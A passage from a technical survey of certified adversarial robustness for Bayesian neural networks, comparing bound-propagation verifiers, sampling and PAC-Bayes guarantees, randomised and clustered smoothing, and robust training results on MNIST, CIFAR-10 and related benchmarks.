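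A one-variable example shows how a linear penalty can tighten a bound. Suppose an activation x always lies between 0 and 1 and has an average of 0.54, and the verifier needs an upper bound on the average of e⁻ˣ. Using only the worst value, x = 0, gives a bound of 1. The line 1 − 0.632x is never below e⁻ˣ between 0 and 1, so its average, 1 − 0.632 × 0.54 = 0.66, is a tighter bound. Berrada and colleagues give this example with x following a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, truncated to the range from 0 to 1, but they print a bound of 0.37, which is below the true average of 0.61. They used the Gaussian's mean before truncation, 1, instead of its mean after truncation, 0.54. This error does not affect the theorem.

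The method requires known bounds on every layer's activations. Gaussian weights are unbounded, so Berrada and colleagues truncate each weight's distribution at three standard deviations. Adams and colleagues object that the proof then excludes most of the posterior. They calculate that for a network with two hidden layers of 48 units, the region that remains holds only 0.1% of the original probability. In a network with 100,000 weights, a typical draw has about 270 weights beyond three standard deviations, so practically no draw lies entirely within the region.

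The objection is correct if the deployed system samples from the original Gaussian. But a developer could deploy the truncated posterior instead, redrawing any weight that falls outside its limits. The certificate would then cover every network the system could draw. Truncation changes each weight's distribution only slightly, so this may be a reasonable choice, though the developer would have to measure accuracy and calibration again.

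Berrada and colleagues, and later Batten and colleagues, tested the six MNIST networks from the 2020 paper. The GIE column in the table gives the average lower bound on P_safe under the full Gaussian posterior. The other two columns give the share of 500 test images for which the averaged decision is provably robust under the truncated posterior.

| Hidden layers × units | ε | GIE | LBP | Functional Lagrangian |
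|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 58.4% | 67.0% | 77.2% |
| 1 × 256 | 0.025 | 51.2% | 66.2% | 76.4% |
| 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 37.3% | 60.2% | 74.6% |
| 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 74.0% | 57.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 26.1% | 79.6% | 87.4% |
| 2 × 1024 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 39.4% | 42.4% |

The functional Lagrangian improved on LBP for every network, and the comparison is fair because both columns concern the same property. GIE falls behind as the networks grow, partly because it needs increasingly wide boxes to capture the full posterior. Truncating the posterior removes that requirement.

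In the comparison by Adams and colleagues, BNN-DP certified larger radii than the functional Lagrangian for all the fully connected classifiers. For the MNIST network with two layers of 256 units, the average radius was 0.0049 with BNN-DP and 0.0023 with the functional Lagrangian. The functional Lagrangian certified larger radii for small convolutional networks. On Fashion-MNIST, with one convolutional layer, it reached 0.00112 with weights cut off at five standard deviations, while BNN-DP reached 0.00065. Adams and colleagues attribute this to the functional Lagrangian covering a smaller share of the posterior in larger networks.

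### How far the methods scale

| Method | Property certified | Weights covered | Large test case | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged IBP bounds, Wicker and colleagues (2021) | Decision | A fixed set of samples | CIFAR-10, two convolutional layers and 512 units, ε = 1/255 | One bound calculation per sampled network |
| Weight boxes, Wicker and colleagues (2023) | Both | Gaussian posterior or samples | Traffic signs, 471,000 parameters, ε = 2/255 (figures in doubt) | 34 seconds per image |
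| PIE and GIE, Batten and colleagues | P_safe | Gaussian posterior | MNIST, 2 × 512 units, about 670,000 weights, ε = 0.001 | Gradients add 0.2% to 3.3% to run time |
| BNN-DP, Adams and colleagues | Decision | Gaussian posterior, layers independent | MNIST, 1 × 512 units, about 407,000 weights, average ε = 0.013 | 2 to 4 seconds for small convolutional networks |
| Functional Lagrangian, Berrada and colleagues | Decision | Truncated Gaussian posterior | MNIST, 2 × 1024 units, about 1.9 million weights, ε = 0.001 | About 530 seconds, of which LBP takes 17 |

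The run times come from different machines, so they don't give a precise ranking of the methods. Adams and colleagues timed two of them on the same convolutional networks, and the functional Lagrangian took more than 50 times as long as BNN-DP. Much of the functional Lagrangian's difficulty lies in the softmax. Berrada and colleagues solve the last step exactly, in time proportional to 3ⁿ for n classes. That means 59,049 small problems for ten classes, which a cluster can solve in milliseconds, but about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for 100 classes.

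Some of the certified radii are too small to matter for digital images. The smallest possible change to a pixel in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so an ε-ball with a radius of 0.001 contains no other 8-bit image. A certificate at that radius can still be useful for sensor readings that vary continuously, or as a measure of progress in verification, but it does not rule out any attack on a stored photograph. This category includes the results of Batten and colleagues and of Berrada and colleagues for the two-layer networks from the 2020 paper, as well as all the radii that BNN-DP reached on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 certificates from Theorem 1, at ε = 1/255, allow each pixel to change by one step.

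Researchers now train much larger BNNs than these. ResNet-18, which Feng and colleagues used in their attacks, has about 11 million weights. At that size, even a box extending five standard deviations on each side contains only about 0.2% of a Gaussian posterior with independent weights. Extending it to six would capture 98%, but the verifier would then have to bound 18 layers in which every weight varies over that range. Batten and colleagues list both effects as limits of their method and suggest replacing bound propagation with tighter verification.

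Theorem 1 avoids the growth in the number of weights because each sampled network is an ordinary one. It can use any verifier for ordinary networks, and it improves whenever those verifiers do. It is therefore the most realistic of the five methods for a large BNN, provided that the system uses a fixed set of networks.

### What the proofs take as given

All five methods start from an approximate posterior. Wicker and colleagues say that inference adds no error to their certificates because training is complete before certification begins. This is true for the set of networks they certify, but not for the exact posterior. If a variational posterior is too narrow, the verifier may prove that 95% of it is safe even though the exact posterior gives considerable probability to unsafe networks that the approximation leaves out.

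The certificates for a whole Gaussian posterior also don't directly cover a deployed system, which averages predictions over a limited number of weight samples. They concern the true expectation, which Berrada and colleagues present as an advantage over a guarantee for a fixed set of sampled weights.

Suppose a proof shows that, in a two-class problem, the true class has an expected probability of at least 0.52 throughout the ball. If the expected probability at some input is exactly 0.52 and individual networks vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 100 draws has a standard error of 0.03 and falls below 0.5 about a quarter of the time. A developer who relies on such a proof therefore needs a larger margin to allow for sampling error. Alternatively, the developer can store the 100 networks and certify their average directly with Theorem 1.

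## Guarantees that hold with a stated confidence

Weight boxes capture too little of the posterior in large networks. Sampling networks from the posterior avoids this problem, because a check on a thousand sampled networks is equally accurate whether the posterior is over a hundred weights or a million. However, the resulting guarantee has a small, known probability of being false. That probability can refer to the draw of the networks, the draw of the training data, or noise added to the input, and each gives a quite different guarantee.

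### Sampling the posterior

Cardelli and colleagues estimate the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is unsafe on a set of inputs, which is one minus the probabilistic robustness P_safe. They define "unsafe" in two ways. In the first, some input in the set moves the softmax output by more than a chosen threshold. In the second, some input changes the predicted label, which is itself drawn at random from the class probabilities. An image whose two most likely classes have similar probabilities under the BNN therefore tends to count as unsafe under the second definition, even if no perturbation has much effect.

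Each sampled network either passes or fails, and the share of failures among n draws is the estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, which Cardelli and colleagues call the Chernoff bound, gives the number of draws that keeps the error below θ except with probability γ:

n ≥ ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

The number of weights does not appear in the formula. An error of 0.05 at 99% confidence requires 1,060 networks, whatever their size.

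Very small failure rates require a different calculation. If a fraction q of the posterior were unsafe, the chance that n networks drawn from it are all safe would be (1 − q)ⁿ. If n is large enough to make this chance less than 1%, and all n networks are safe, we can say with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below q.

| Aim | Networks needed |
|---|---|
| Error of 0.05 at 99% confidence | 1,060 |
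| Error of 0.05 at 99.9999% confidence | 2,902 |
| Error of 0.005 at 99% confidence | about 106,000 |
| Failure rate below 1% at 99% confidence, no failures seen | 459 |
| Failure rate below one in a million at 99% confidence, no failures seen | about 4.6 million |

The number of draws needed grows slowly with the required confidence but quickly with the required precision. A single failure among the draws would raise the last figure to about 6.6 million.

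Cardelli and colleagues set both θ and γ to 0.075, which requires 292 draws. They often stop earlier by using Massart's bound, which needs fewer draws when the true probability is near 0 or 1. For example, 171 draws are enough if the probability is known to be at most 0.1. Since the probability isn't known in advance, their algorithm computes a confidence interval after every draw and stops once the sample is large enough for that interval. Repeatedly checking an interval to decide when to stop can make it exclude the true probability more often than its stated error rate. Fixing the sample at 292 draws from the start avoids this risk.

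Hoeffding's inequality also assumes independent draws. These are easy to generate from a Gaussian posterior, but successive samples from an HMC chain are correlated. One can instead draw at random from a stored list of HMC networks, but the guarantee then applies only to that list, and if the list is short, checking every network on it is simpler.

### What the sampled networks showed

Cardelli and colleagues ran a formal verifier on a BNN with one hidden layer of 512 units, using only two images chosen at random from the ones and sevens in MNIST. They varied a single small feature in each image because the verifier could not handle changes to the whole image. With HMC and variational inference, the estimated robustness fell gradually as the perturbation grew. With Monte Carlo dropout, it dropped sharply from 1 to 0, so nearly all the sampled networks passed or failed together. The three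 methods were similarly accurate. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that dropout underestimates the uncertainty about the weights, which agrees with the holes that Gal and Smith found in its uncertainty.

For larger problems, they replaced the verifier with the fast gradient sign method and PGD, and attacked each sampled network separately. They used 50 images from the full ten-digit MNIST set, and a two-class set of German traffic signs with a convolutional BNN of about 4.3 million weights. HMC gave the most robust posterior on the traffic signs, but its networks were sometimes less accurate than those from the other two methods. On digits, HMC did relatively well against strong attacks, while dropout looked competitive only against weak ones. The HMC network for digits was about 87% accurate, which is low for MNIST.

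PGD can miss adversarial examples, and drawing more networks does not correct this, so these larger results do not guarantee safety. The statistical bound limits the error in the estimated share of networks that withstand the attack, but the share that are safe may be much smaller.

### When the weights change at every prediction

If a system draws a single new network for each prediction, an attacker must choose an input before knowing which network will process it. The attack then succeeds with probability at most 1 − P_safe, and counting failures among sampled networks bounds this probability directly. But a limit of one in a million takes 4.6 million checks per input. Cardelli and colleagues report an average of 120 seconds per image for at most 292 networks, or at least 0.4 seconds per network. At that speed, checking 4.6 million networks would take at least three weeks per image.

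Systems that average several fresh networks can do far better, because the verifier's numerical bounds hold more information than a pass or a fail. The following calculation applies Hoeffding's inequality twice and does not come from a published paper. In a two-class problem, let L(w) be the lower bound from IBP on the true class's probability throughout the ε-ball, for the network with weights w. Suppose that L averages 0.70 over 1,060 sampled networks. With 99% confidence, its expected value is then at least 0.65. If the deployed system averages N fresh networks, the chance that their average L falls below 0.5 is at most

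exp(−2N × 0.15²)

This is 1.1% for N = 100 and less than one in a million for N = 308. As long as the average L stays above 0.5, no input in the ball changes the decision. So 1,060 checks in advance and 308 networks per prediction replace 4.6 million checks. The saving depends on L averaging well above 0.5. If it had averaged 0.56, the same one-in-a-million limit would take about 69,000 networks per prediction.

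The stated confidence also has to cover every input the developer makes a claim about. If each of 1,000 images has a separate 99% guarantee, up to ten guarantees could be wrong on average. For all 1,000 to hold together with 99% confidence, each needs a failure probability of one in 100,000. This raises the number of sampled networks from 1,060 to 2,442 for an error of 0.05, and the same networks can be used for every image.

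### Guarantees about new data

These calculations all cover inputs that the developer already has. The simplest way to extend them to unseen inputs is to use a held-out test set. If a verifier certifies 60% of 10,000 random test images, then by Hoeffding's inequality, the share for the whole population is within 1.6 percentage points of that figure, with 99% confidence. PAC-Bayes bounds, named after "probably approximately correct" learning, are meant to give such a guarantee from the training data alone.

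Sabanayagam and colleagues start from a general bound of this kind. For n training points and a distribution q over the weights, with probability at least 1 − β,

average loss on new data ≤ average training loss + (1/t) · [ (KL(q ‖ prior) + ln(1/β)) / n + ψ(t) ]

Here t is a free positive number, and ψ(t) measures how widely the loss can vary from one data point to the next. The probability is over the draw of the training set, so the bound is false for at most a fraction β of possible training sets. The new data must come from the same distribution as the training data, and the prior must not depend on the training data.

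The bound holds for every q at once, which makes it attractive for BNNs because it doesn't require showing that q is close to the true posterior. A poor variational approximation may have a high training loss or a large KL term, but its bound is still valid.

Both losses are averages over networks drawn from q, so PAC-Bayes bounds do not certify any single weight setting, as *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) points out. This matters less for a BNN because, with the negative log-likelihood, the loss of its averaged prediction never exceeds the average loss of the individual networks. The same is true under attack, because the bound, like the robust likelihood, allows a different worst input for each network.

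### The certificates for linear regression

Sabanayagam and colleagues apply the bound to linear regression, where the worst-case loss has an exact formula. They cover both the ordinary posterior and the adversarial Gibbs posterior, and both clean and attacked test data. When the Gibbs posterior faces the same attack radius ε in testing as in training, the certificate is

average adversarial loss ≤ (1/2n) ln det U_d + YᵀU_n⁻¹Y / (nkσ²) + (1/n) ln(1/β) + s² / (2(1 − c))

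X and Y are the training inputs and labels, σ² is the label noise variance, and σ_p² is the prior variance. The matrix U_d is kI + (2σ_p²/σ²)XᵀX, where k = 1 + 2nε²σ_p²/σ² and I is the identity matrix. U_n is the same with XXᵀ in place of XᵀX. The constants c and s² describe how variable the loss is.

The assumptions are strong. The labels must come from a true linear rule with Gaussian noise of known variance, and the prior variance must be below σ²/(2(σ_x² + ε²)), where σ_x² is the variance parameter of the inputs. The constant s² also depends on the length of the true weight vector, which is unknown in any real problem, so a user would have to assume an upper limit on that length.

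The last term of the certificate does not shrink as data accumulate. The synthetic problem that Sabanayagam and colleagues used has five features, σ² = 1/9, σ_p² = 0.01 and a true weight vector of squared length 0.5. If σ_x² is 1 and ε is 0.1, then c is 0.18, s² is 12.5 and the last term is 7.6. The true weights have an average adversarial loss of about 0.5. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, the certificate stays about fifteen times too high however many training points there are.

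The certificate for the ordinary posterior under attack is also usable only below a certain training set size, because it includes the term dε²σ_p²/(σ² − 2nε²σ_p²), where d is the number of features and n is the number of training points. With the same numbers, the denominator changes sign at n = 556. Beyond that, the term is negative, although it should represent the damage from the attack, so the formula is unusable at that radius. The printed theorem does not state this limit. The certificate for the Gibbs posterior with matching radii has no such term.

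Sabanayagam and colleagues checked the certificates only on synthetic data, with 10 to 10,000 training points. They describe the certificates as the first rigorous PAC-Bayes bounds for adversarial robustness and accept that they may look conservative. Their tests on seven real datasets measured the loss on held-out data and did not test the certificates. With ε = 0.1, the robust posterior had a lower average adversarial loss on all seven. The largest drop, from 1.254 to 1.218, was on Abalone, a dataset for predicting the age of shellfish. On Air Foil the loss fell from 1.2194 to 1.2175, well within the standard deviation of 0.008 across five runs. The clean loss rose slightly on five datasets and fell slightly on two. These results are good evidence that robust inference helps a linear model under attack.

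### PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks

A bound on an error rate is vacuous if it is 100% or more, since every classifier satisfies it. Large networks tend to have vacuous bounds because of the KL term. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) gives a typical adversarial version. The error under attack of a network with random weights is at most its error under attack on the training set plus

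4 √((KL + ln(2n/β)) / n)

With 50,000 training images and β = 0.01, this term alone exceeds 100% unless the KL divergence is below about 3,100. If each weight's posterior is centred on the prior mean and has half the prior's standard deviation, each weight adds 0.318 to the KL divergence, so a network with 10,000 such weights exceeds the limit. The 401,408 weights between an MNIST image and 512 hidden units would add about 128,000, and the term would drop below 100% only with more than two million training images.

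Sharper bounds exist for clean data. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* cites non-vacuous results for fairly small image classifiers with large training sets, and for language models. But *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) describes the best bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than test-set estimates. It adds that on tasks such as CIFAR-10, the approach becomes equivalent to holding out a test set, but with extra complexity.

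Attacks make the task harder, because robustness transfers poorly from training images to new ones. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) measured the gap between training and test performance for VGG networks, a family of convolutional image classifiers:

| Gap between training and test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 1.13% | 9.21% | 23.61% |
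| Attacked images | 9.67% | 51.41% | 78.82% |

A correct upper bound on the gap for these networks can't be smaller than the gap. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, even a bound equal to the gap would guarantee little.

Proving a weaker guarantee is one way to get a tighter bound. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) bounds the risk of a weighted majority vote averaged over perturbations instead of at the worst one. The bound can be tight, and a training method can minimise it directly. But like the stochastic channel, an average over perturbations can hide a rare perturbation that always succeeds, so the result does not replace a certificate.

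There is little evidence on non-vacuous worst-case bounds. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Mustafa and colleagues whose title claims such bounds for adversarial risk in stochastic neural networks, a class that includes BNNs. *S2O* (2026) uses a robust PAC-Bayes bound to motivate an adversarial training method, but a bound can serve that purpose even if its numerical value is vacuous. It is unclear whether any adversarial bound from 2025 or 2026 is non-vacuous for a neural network of practical size.

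What a PAC-Bayes bound guarantees depends on the choice of loss. If the training loss is computed on PGD attacks, the bound applies only to future performance against the same PGD attack. If the loss is 1 whenever IBP fails to certify the right answer and 0 otherwise, the bound covers every attack in the ε-ball, but it is loose because of both IBP and PAC-Bayes.

### Noise on the inputs

Randomised smoothing runs the classifier many times, adding fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input each time, and returns the most common label. With a BNN, it can also draw new weights for each run. The method needs neither a verifier nor a KL divergence, and its certificate applies to the resulting smoothed classifier.

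Suppose the classifier returns class A with probability p when the noise is centred on x. If an attacker moves the centre by a Euclidean distance r, the probability of class A is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, derive their own guarantees from this bound, which rests on the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The lemma identifies the worst classifier that is consistent with p. It is one whose region for class A ends at a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. Only the noise along that direction matters, so the problem has one dimension however many pixels the image has.

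Class A keeps its majority as long as this probability stays above one half, which means up to a radius of

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. The true p is unknown, so the system estimates a lower limit for it from samples. If 1,000 runs all return class A, then p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is 0.62. With 100,000 unanimous runs, the radius is 0.95. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also hides more of the image and usually lowers p.

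Most BNN certificates use the maximum norm. Converting a Euclidean radius to that norm divides it by √d for an input with d numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a Euclidean radius of 0.95 guarantees only ε = 4.4/255. The usual test radius of 8/255 would need a Euclidean radius of 1.74.

The method works for deep networks because the proof uses only the classifier's outputs. However, it needs a lot of computation at run time, since every prediction takes many runs of the classifier.

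### Smoothing as a special case of Bayesian inference

Arce and colleagues show that smoothing is a special case of the defence in which their model infers the original input from a possibly corrupted one. They fix the weights at their most probable values, treat every original input as equally plausible in advance, and assume that the corruption is Gaussian noise. The original input then has a Gaussian distribution centred on the received input, and averaging over this distribution is the same calculation as smoothing.

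This gives smoothing a Bayesian interpretation, but it does not make the rest of their framework certifiable. They derive no radius, and fixing the weights removes the posterior that defines a BNN. Treating every array of pixels as equally plausible is also unrealistic, because most arrays look like static.

Their result extends to the full posterior over the weights, provided that the other two choices stay in place. The Gaussian bound applies to any function with values between 0 and 1, including the posterior predictive probability of a class, so one still obtains a certified radius. The argument fails with a more realistic prior over images or a channel that depends on the weights, because the system then no longer averages over plain Gaussian noise around the input.

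In the Bayesian model, the Gaussian channel is an assumption about how the attacker behaves, whereas in a smoothing certificate the defender adds the Gaussian noise and the attacker may choose any shift up to r.

### Clustered smoothing

Averaging works badly when a predictor has several distinct answers. If an oncoming car will either turn across the road or wait, the average of the two paths is one that no driver would take. Figueiredo and colleagues smooth each answer separately:

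1. Run the predictor N times, with fresh noise on the input and a fresh draw of its internal randomness.
2. Group the outputs into clusters.
3. In each cluster, and for each output coordinate, discard a fraction α of the values at each end and average the rest.
4. Return one of the cluster averages at random, in proportion to the size of its cluster.

The certificate defines a box around most of each cluster and gives a lower bound on the probability that the output falls in one of the boxes for every input within distance r. Trimming helps because it prevents a few outlying samples from moving the average outside its box.

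For example, with a single cluster, N = 30 and α = 0.2, the smoother discards the six lowest and six highest values. The average is then sure to stay in the box if at least 24 of the 30 samples fall inside it. If each sample falls inside with probability 0.9, at least 24 do so 97% of the time. When the attacker moves the input by half a standard deviation of the noise, the Gaussian bound lowers 0.9 to 0.78, and the certified probability drops to 51%.

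Figueiredo and colleagues tested the method on human driving data from a simulator, using TrajFlow, a model that predicts the paths of other vehicles. Their simulated car went ahead if the predicted probability that the other driver would wait was above 95%. They counted a decision as risky if both vehicles went. Over 200 cases, the rate of risky decisions was 16.5% with trimmed smoothing and no clusters, 7.5% with plain averaging and 2.5% with clusters. Caution alone can lower this rate, since a car that never moved would have a rate of 0%. Predictions with clustering were also 27% closer than those with trimmed smoothing to TrajFlow's predictions on noisy inputs. The abstract describes this as distance to the "groundtruth distribution", but the comparison does not use the paths that drivers actually took.

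In the second experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to fly through one of two gaps between obstacles. In the run described, 36 of 100 flights crashed without smoothing, 41 with trimmed smoothing and 10 with clustered smoothing. The trimmed average of the two routes often led straight into an obstacle. Clustered smoothing had 76% fewer crashes than trimmed smoothing, whereas the abstract claims a 90% reduction. When PGD altered the controller's observations, clustered smoothing kept its performance up to a larger attack radius than the other two controllers.

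The theorem covers BNNs, but neither experiment used one. The quadrotor's certificate applies to the commanded action at one control step at a time and does not guarantee that the quadrotor avoids collisions. If the action had an independent 97% chance of falling in its boxes at each step, it would do so throughout a 64-step flight only 14% of the time.

The theorem requires the same clusters for every input in the ball, but the algorithm builds them from samples around one input. A deployed system receives only the input that the attacker supplied. It can build clusters around that input and certify that the original input, processed with the same clusters, would probably also give an output in the boxes. This does not guarantee that clusters built separately around the two inputs would agree. Figueiredo and colleagues note that the bound can also weaken as the number of clusters grows.

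### How the guarantees compare

| Method | What is random | What it proves | What could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling the posterior | The networks drawn from the approximate posterior | The share of unsafe networks, for one input and its ε-ball, is within θ of the estimate | Correlated draws, an attack used in place of a verifier, or a deployed system that samples from another distribution |
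| PAC-Bayes | The training set | The average adversarial loss on new data is below the bound | New data from a different distribution, a prior chosen after seeing the training data or, in the linear certificates, labels that do not follow the assumed model |
| Randomised smoothing | The noise on the input, and the weights if the system redraws them | The smoothed label does not change for any shift up to r or, with clusters, the output falls in the boxes with a stated probability | Deployment without the noise, a shift larger than r in the Euclidean norm, or clusters rebuilt for each input |

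## Training experiments: accuracy against certified robustness

Without robust training, a posterior may have little robustness to certify. The HMC network that Feng and colleagues attacked on Fashion-MNIST kept only 6.7% accuracy at ε = 0.1. With the robust likelihood, Wicker and colleagues certified up to 73% of the same test set at that radius, though their network had a different architecture. Robust training clearly changes the posterior, but it is less clear how much it reduces accuracy, or whether a BNN gains anything over an ordinary network trained in the same way.

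### Three ways to train the same network

Wicker and colleagues trained each BNN with three likelihoods: the standard one, a robust one that estimates the worst case with PGD, and a robust one that bounds it with IBP. They used five inference methods: HMC, SWAG, Bayes by Backprop, and two variational methods called NoisyAdam and VOGN, which scale each update by an estimate of the loss's curvature. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the network had one hidden layer of 512 units. Wicker and colleagues also verified every posterior with LBP, which gives tighter bounds, because networks trained with IBP might appear robust only when checked with IBP.

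On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the five standard posteriors were about equally accurate, but their certified accuracy was exactly zero. PGD training raised accuracy under attack to around 80% for every method, but certified accuracy stayed at 0%. IBP training gave similar accuracy under attack and also produced certificates. The best posterior, from SWAG, had a certified accuracy of about 75%.

The robust accuracy of the SWAG network is therefore between 75% and roughly 80%. The upper figure may be too high because of the errors that Feng and colleagues found in the attack code, but those errors do not affect the certified 75%.

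Fashion-MNIST followed the same pattern, except that PGD training raised the accuracy certified with LBP much more than it had on MNIST. Wicker and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the less accurate Fashion-MNIST networks were easier to attack, so PGD found stronger adversarial examples to train on. The result shows that a certified accuracy of zero can be partly due to the verifier, and that training against attacks sometimes produces robustness that a tighter verifier can confirm.

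The CIFAR-10 experiments used only SWAG, NoisyAdam and VOGN, because not all the methods could train a reasonably accurate BNN on this dataset. At ε = 1/255, SWAG with IBP training reached a certified accuracy of about 50% and a clean accuracy of around 60%, so about five in six correctly classified images had a certificate. Standard and PGD training gave certified accuracies close to zero.

Wicker and colleagues describe two different networks for CIFAR-10, and it is unclear which one produced the results. The network in the main paper has two convolutional layers with 32 filters each and a fully connected layer of 512 units. The one in the supplement has convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters and a fully connected layer of 100 units, so it has about a fifth as many weights. In the supplement, they also describe enlarging the training set from 60,000 to 100,000 images by shifting and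 flipping, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The 60,000 figure is probably a slip, since they write that they drew the images from the training set. If it did include the test images, the reported accuracies would be too high.

### A doubled radius

Certified accuracy at one value of ε can exaggerate a difference between networks. For example, doubling every image's certified radius from 0.06 to 0.12 would raise certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 from 0% to 100%.

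Wicker and colleagues also used a binary search with linear bounds to find the largest radius ε at which they could certify the decision for each image. IBP training roughly doubled the average radius on all three datasets, compared with both standard and PGD training. The standard networks therefore had some certifiable robustness, but only at radii smaller than the chosen ε. The average radius is a fairer measure of what training achieved than the rise from 0% to 75%.

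### How the settings affect the result

When Wicker and colleagues trained on MNIST with IBP, lowering λ, the weight on the clean probability, from 0.75 to 0.25 raised the certified accuracy of Bayes by Backprop by about 50 percentage points. Certified accuracy also changed a good deal for NoisyAdam and VOGN. With PGD training, SWAG was the most sensitive method, and each 0.25 reduction in λ raised its accuracy under attack by about 20 percentage points.

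The cap on the loss helps to explain this. If a network is correct and fully confident at the centre of a ball, its loss is at most 0.29 at λ = 0.75, compared with 1.39 at λ = 0.25, even if it fails completely at the worst input in the ball. The loss therefore does little to steer inference away from such networks at λ = 0.75.

The training radius η also matters. When Wicker and colleagues trained with IBP at an η below the test radius of 0.1, certified accuracy fell. An η far above the test radius also hurt the variational methods. With PGD training, HMC and NoisyAdam hardly changed, but SWAG and Bayes by Backprop had trouble at η = 0.15, which Wicker and colleagues attribute to the network's small size.

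Drawing ε from a continuous distribution made IBP training less effective but slightly helped PGD training, raising accuracy under attack by about 4% on average for the Rayleigh distribution and 5% for the exponential. At a scale of 0.1, 61% of draws from a Rayleigh distribution exceed 0.1 and 14% exceed 0.2. For the exponential, 37% exceed 0.1 and 14% exceed 0.2. IBP's boxes may be so loose at these larger radii that nearly every weight setting gets a worst-case probability close to zero, which would give inference little basis for preferring some weights over others. PGD does not have this problem because it evaluates the network at specific inputs.

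### Results under attack only

Liu and colleagues tested Adv-BNN on larger networks and harder images than Wicker and colleagues did, but did not compute certificates. The table compares Adv-BNN with an ordinary adversarially trained network, both using the VGG architecture, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143, a subset of ImageNet with 64 × 64 images.

| Data | ε | Ordinary network | Adv-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
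| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 31.1% | 45.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.07 | 10.3% | 18.6% |
| ImageNet-143 | 0 | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-143 | 0.01 | 23.0% | 39.3% |
| ImageNet-143 | 0.02 | 7.5% | 24.6% |

These results come from the attack that computes each gradient from a single draw of the weights. On STL-10, Zimmermann averaged the gradients over multiple draws, which lowered Adv-BNN's accuracy by a further 7.3 points at ε = 0.035 and 12.5 points at ε = 0.07. Drops of the same size on CIFAR-10 would leave Adv-BNN ahead of the ordinary network at the smaller radius but behind it at the larger one. Zimmermann did not test CIFAR-10, so this is only a rough guide.

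On STL-10, Liu and colleagues' ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 63.2% and an accuracy of 27.4% under attack at ε = 0.035. Zimmermann tuned the adversarial training of his own ordinary network, and the corresponding figures were 53.9% and 30.6%. Adv-BNN had 59.9% clean accuracy and 30.3% under his stronger attack. A straight line between the two ordinary networks' results gives 28.5% accuracy under attack at Adv-BNN's clean accuracy, so Adv-BNN is less than two points above the line. At ε = 0.07 it is about 0.2 points above. Most of its apparent advantage could therefore come from a different balance between clean accuracy and robustness, which an ordinary network can also reach with tuning.

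Arce and colleagues trained a convolutional BNN on MNIST with several versions of their stochastic channel, allowing perturbations of up to 2 in Euclidean distance. These include every change of up to 0.071 per pixel, but also much larger changes to a few pixels, so the results are not comparable with those at ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm.

| Training data | Clean | 50 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|
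| Clean images | 96% | 6% |
| Half clean, half one-step attacks | 87% | 14% |
| Half clean, half one-step attacks with added noise | 96% | 67% |
| One-step attacks with added noise only | 84% | 58% |
| Mixture of several noisy attacks | 97% | 70% |
| Half clean, half attacks from a trained neural network | 96% | 60% |

Adding Gaussian noise to the one-step attack raised accuracy under PGD from 14% to 67%. However, the baseline is weak because it trains with a single attack step, whereas Mądry and colleagues used multi-step PGD. The baseline also lost nine points of clean accuracy that the noisy version kept. The experiment shows that noise improves one-step adversarial training of this BNN, but not that a stochastic channel is better than training with a strong attack.

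The same approach worked for regression. On a dataset of wine quality scores, PGD increased the root-mean-square error of an undefended BNN from 0.75 to 15.19. The error rose from 0.74 to 1.09 for the BNN trained with the mixture of attacks, from 0.79 to 0.90 for the one trained with the trained attacker, and to 6.46 for the one-step baseline.

None of these BNNs has a certificate, so a better attack might still break many of the test images that survived PGD.

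### Certified training of ordinary networks

Ordinary networks provide the natural standard for comparison, and research on training them for certificates has continued since 2021. Melis and colleagues describe several methods that soften IBP training by combining it with attacks. SABR applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole ε-ball. TAPS divides the network in two and trains the first part with IBP and the second with adversarial training. MTL-IBP, which they rate as relatively close to the state of the art, minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

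loss = (1 − α) · PGD loss + α · IBP loss

The robust likelihood is similar in structure to MTL-IBP, but has a clean term in place of the PGD term. One could replace the clean term with the probability under a PGD attack and leave the rest of the inference algorithm unchanged.

*CTBENCH* (2024), a library and benchmark for certified training, contains results for IBP and TAPS on ordinary convolutional networks. The next table compares some of them with the best BNN results.

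| Network | Data and ε | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNN, SWAG with IBP training (Wicker and colleagues) | MNIST, 0.1 | Shown only in a plot | About 75% |
| Ordinary, IBP (*CTBENCH*) | MNIST, 0.1 | 98.87% | 98.26% |
| BNN, SWAG with IBP training (Wicker and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | About 60% | About 50% |
| Ordinary, IBP (*CTBENCH*) | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% |
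| Ordinary, TAPS (*CTBENCH*) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.96% | 35.25% |

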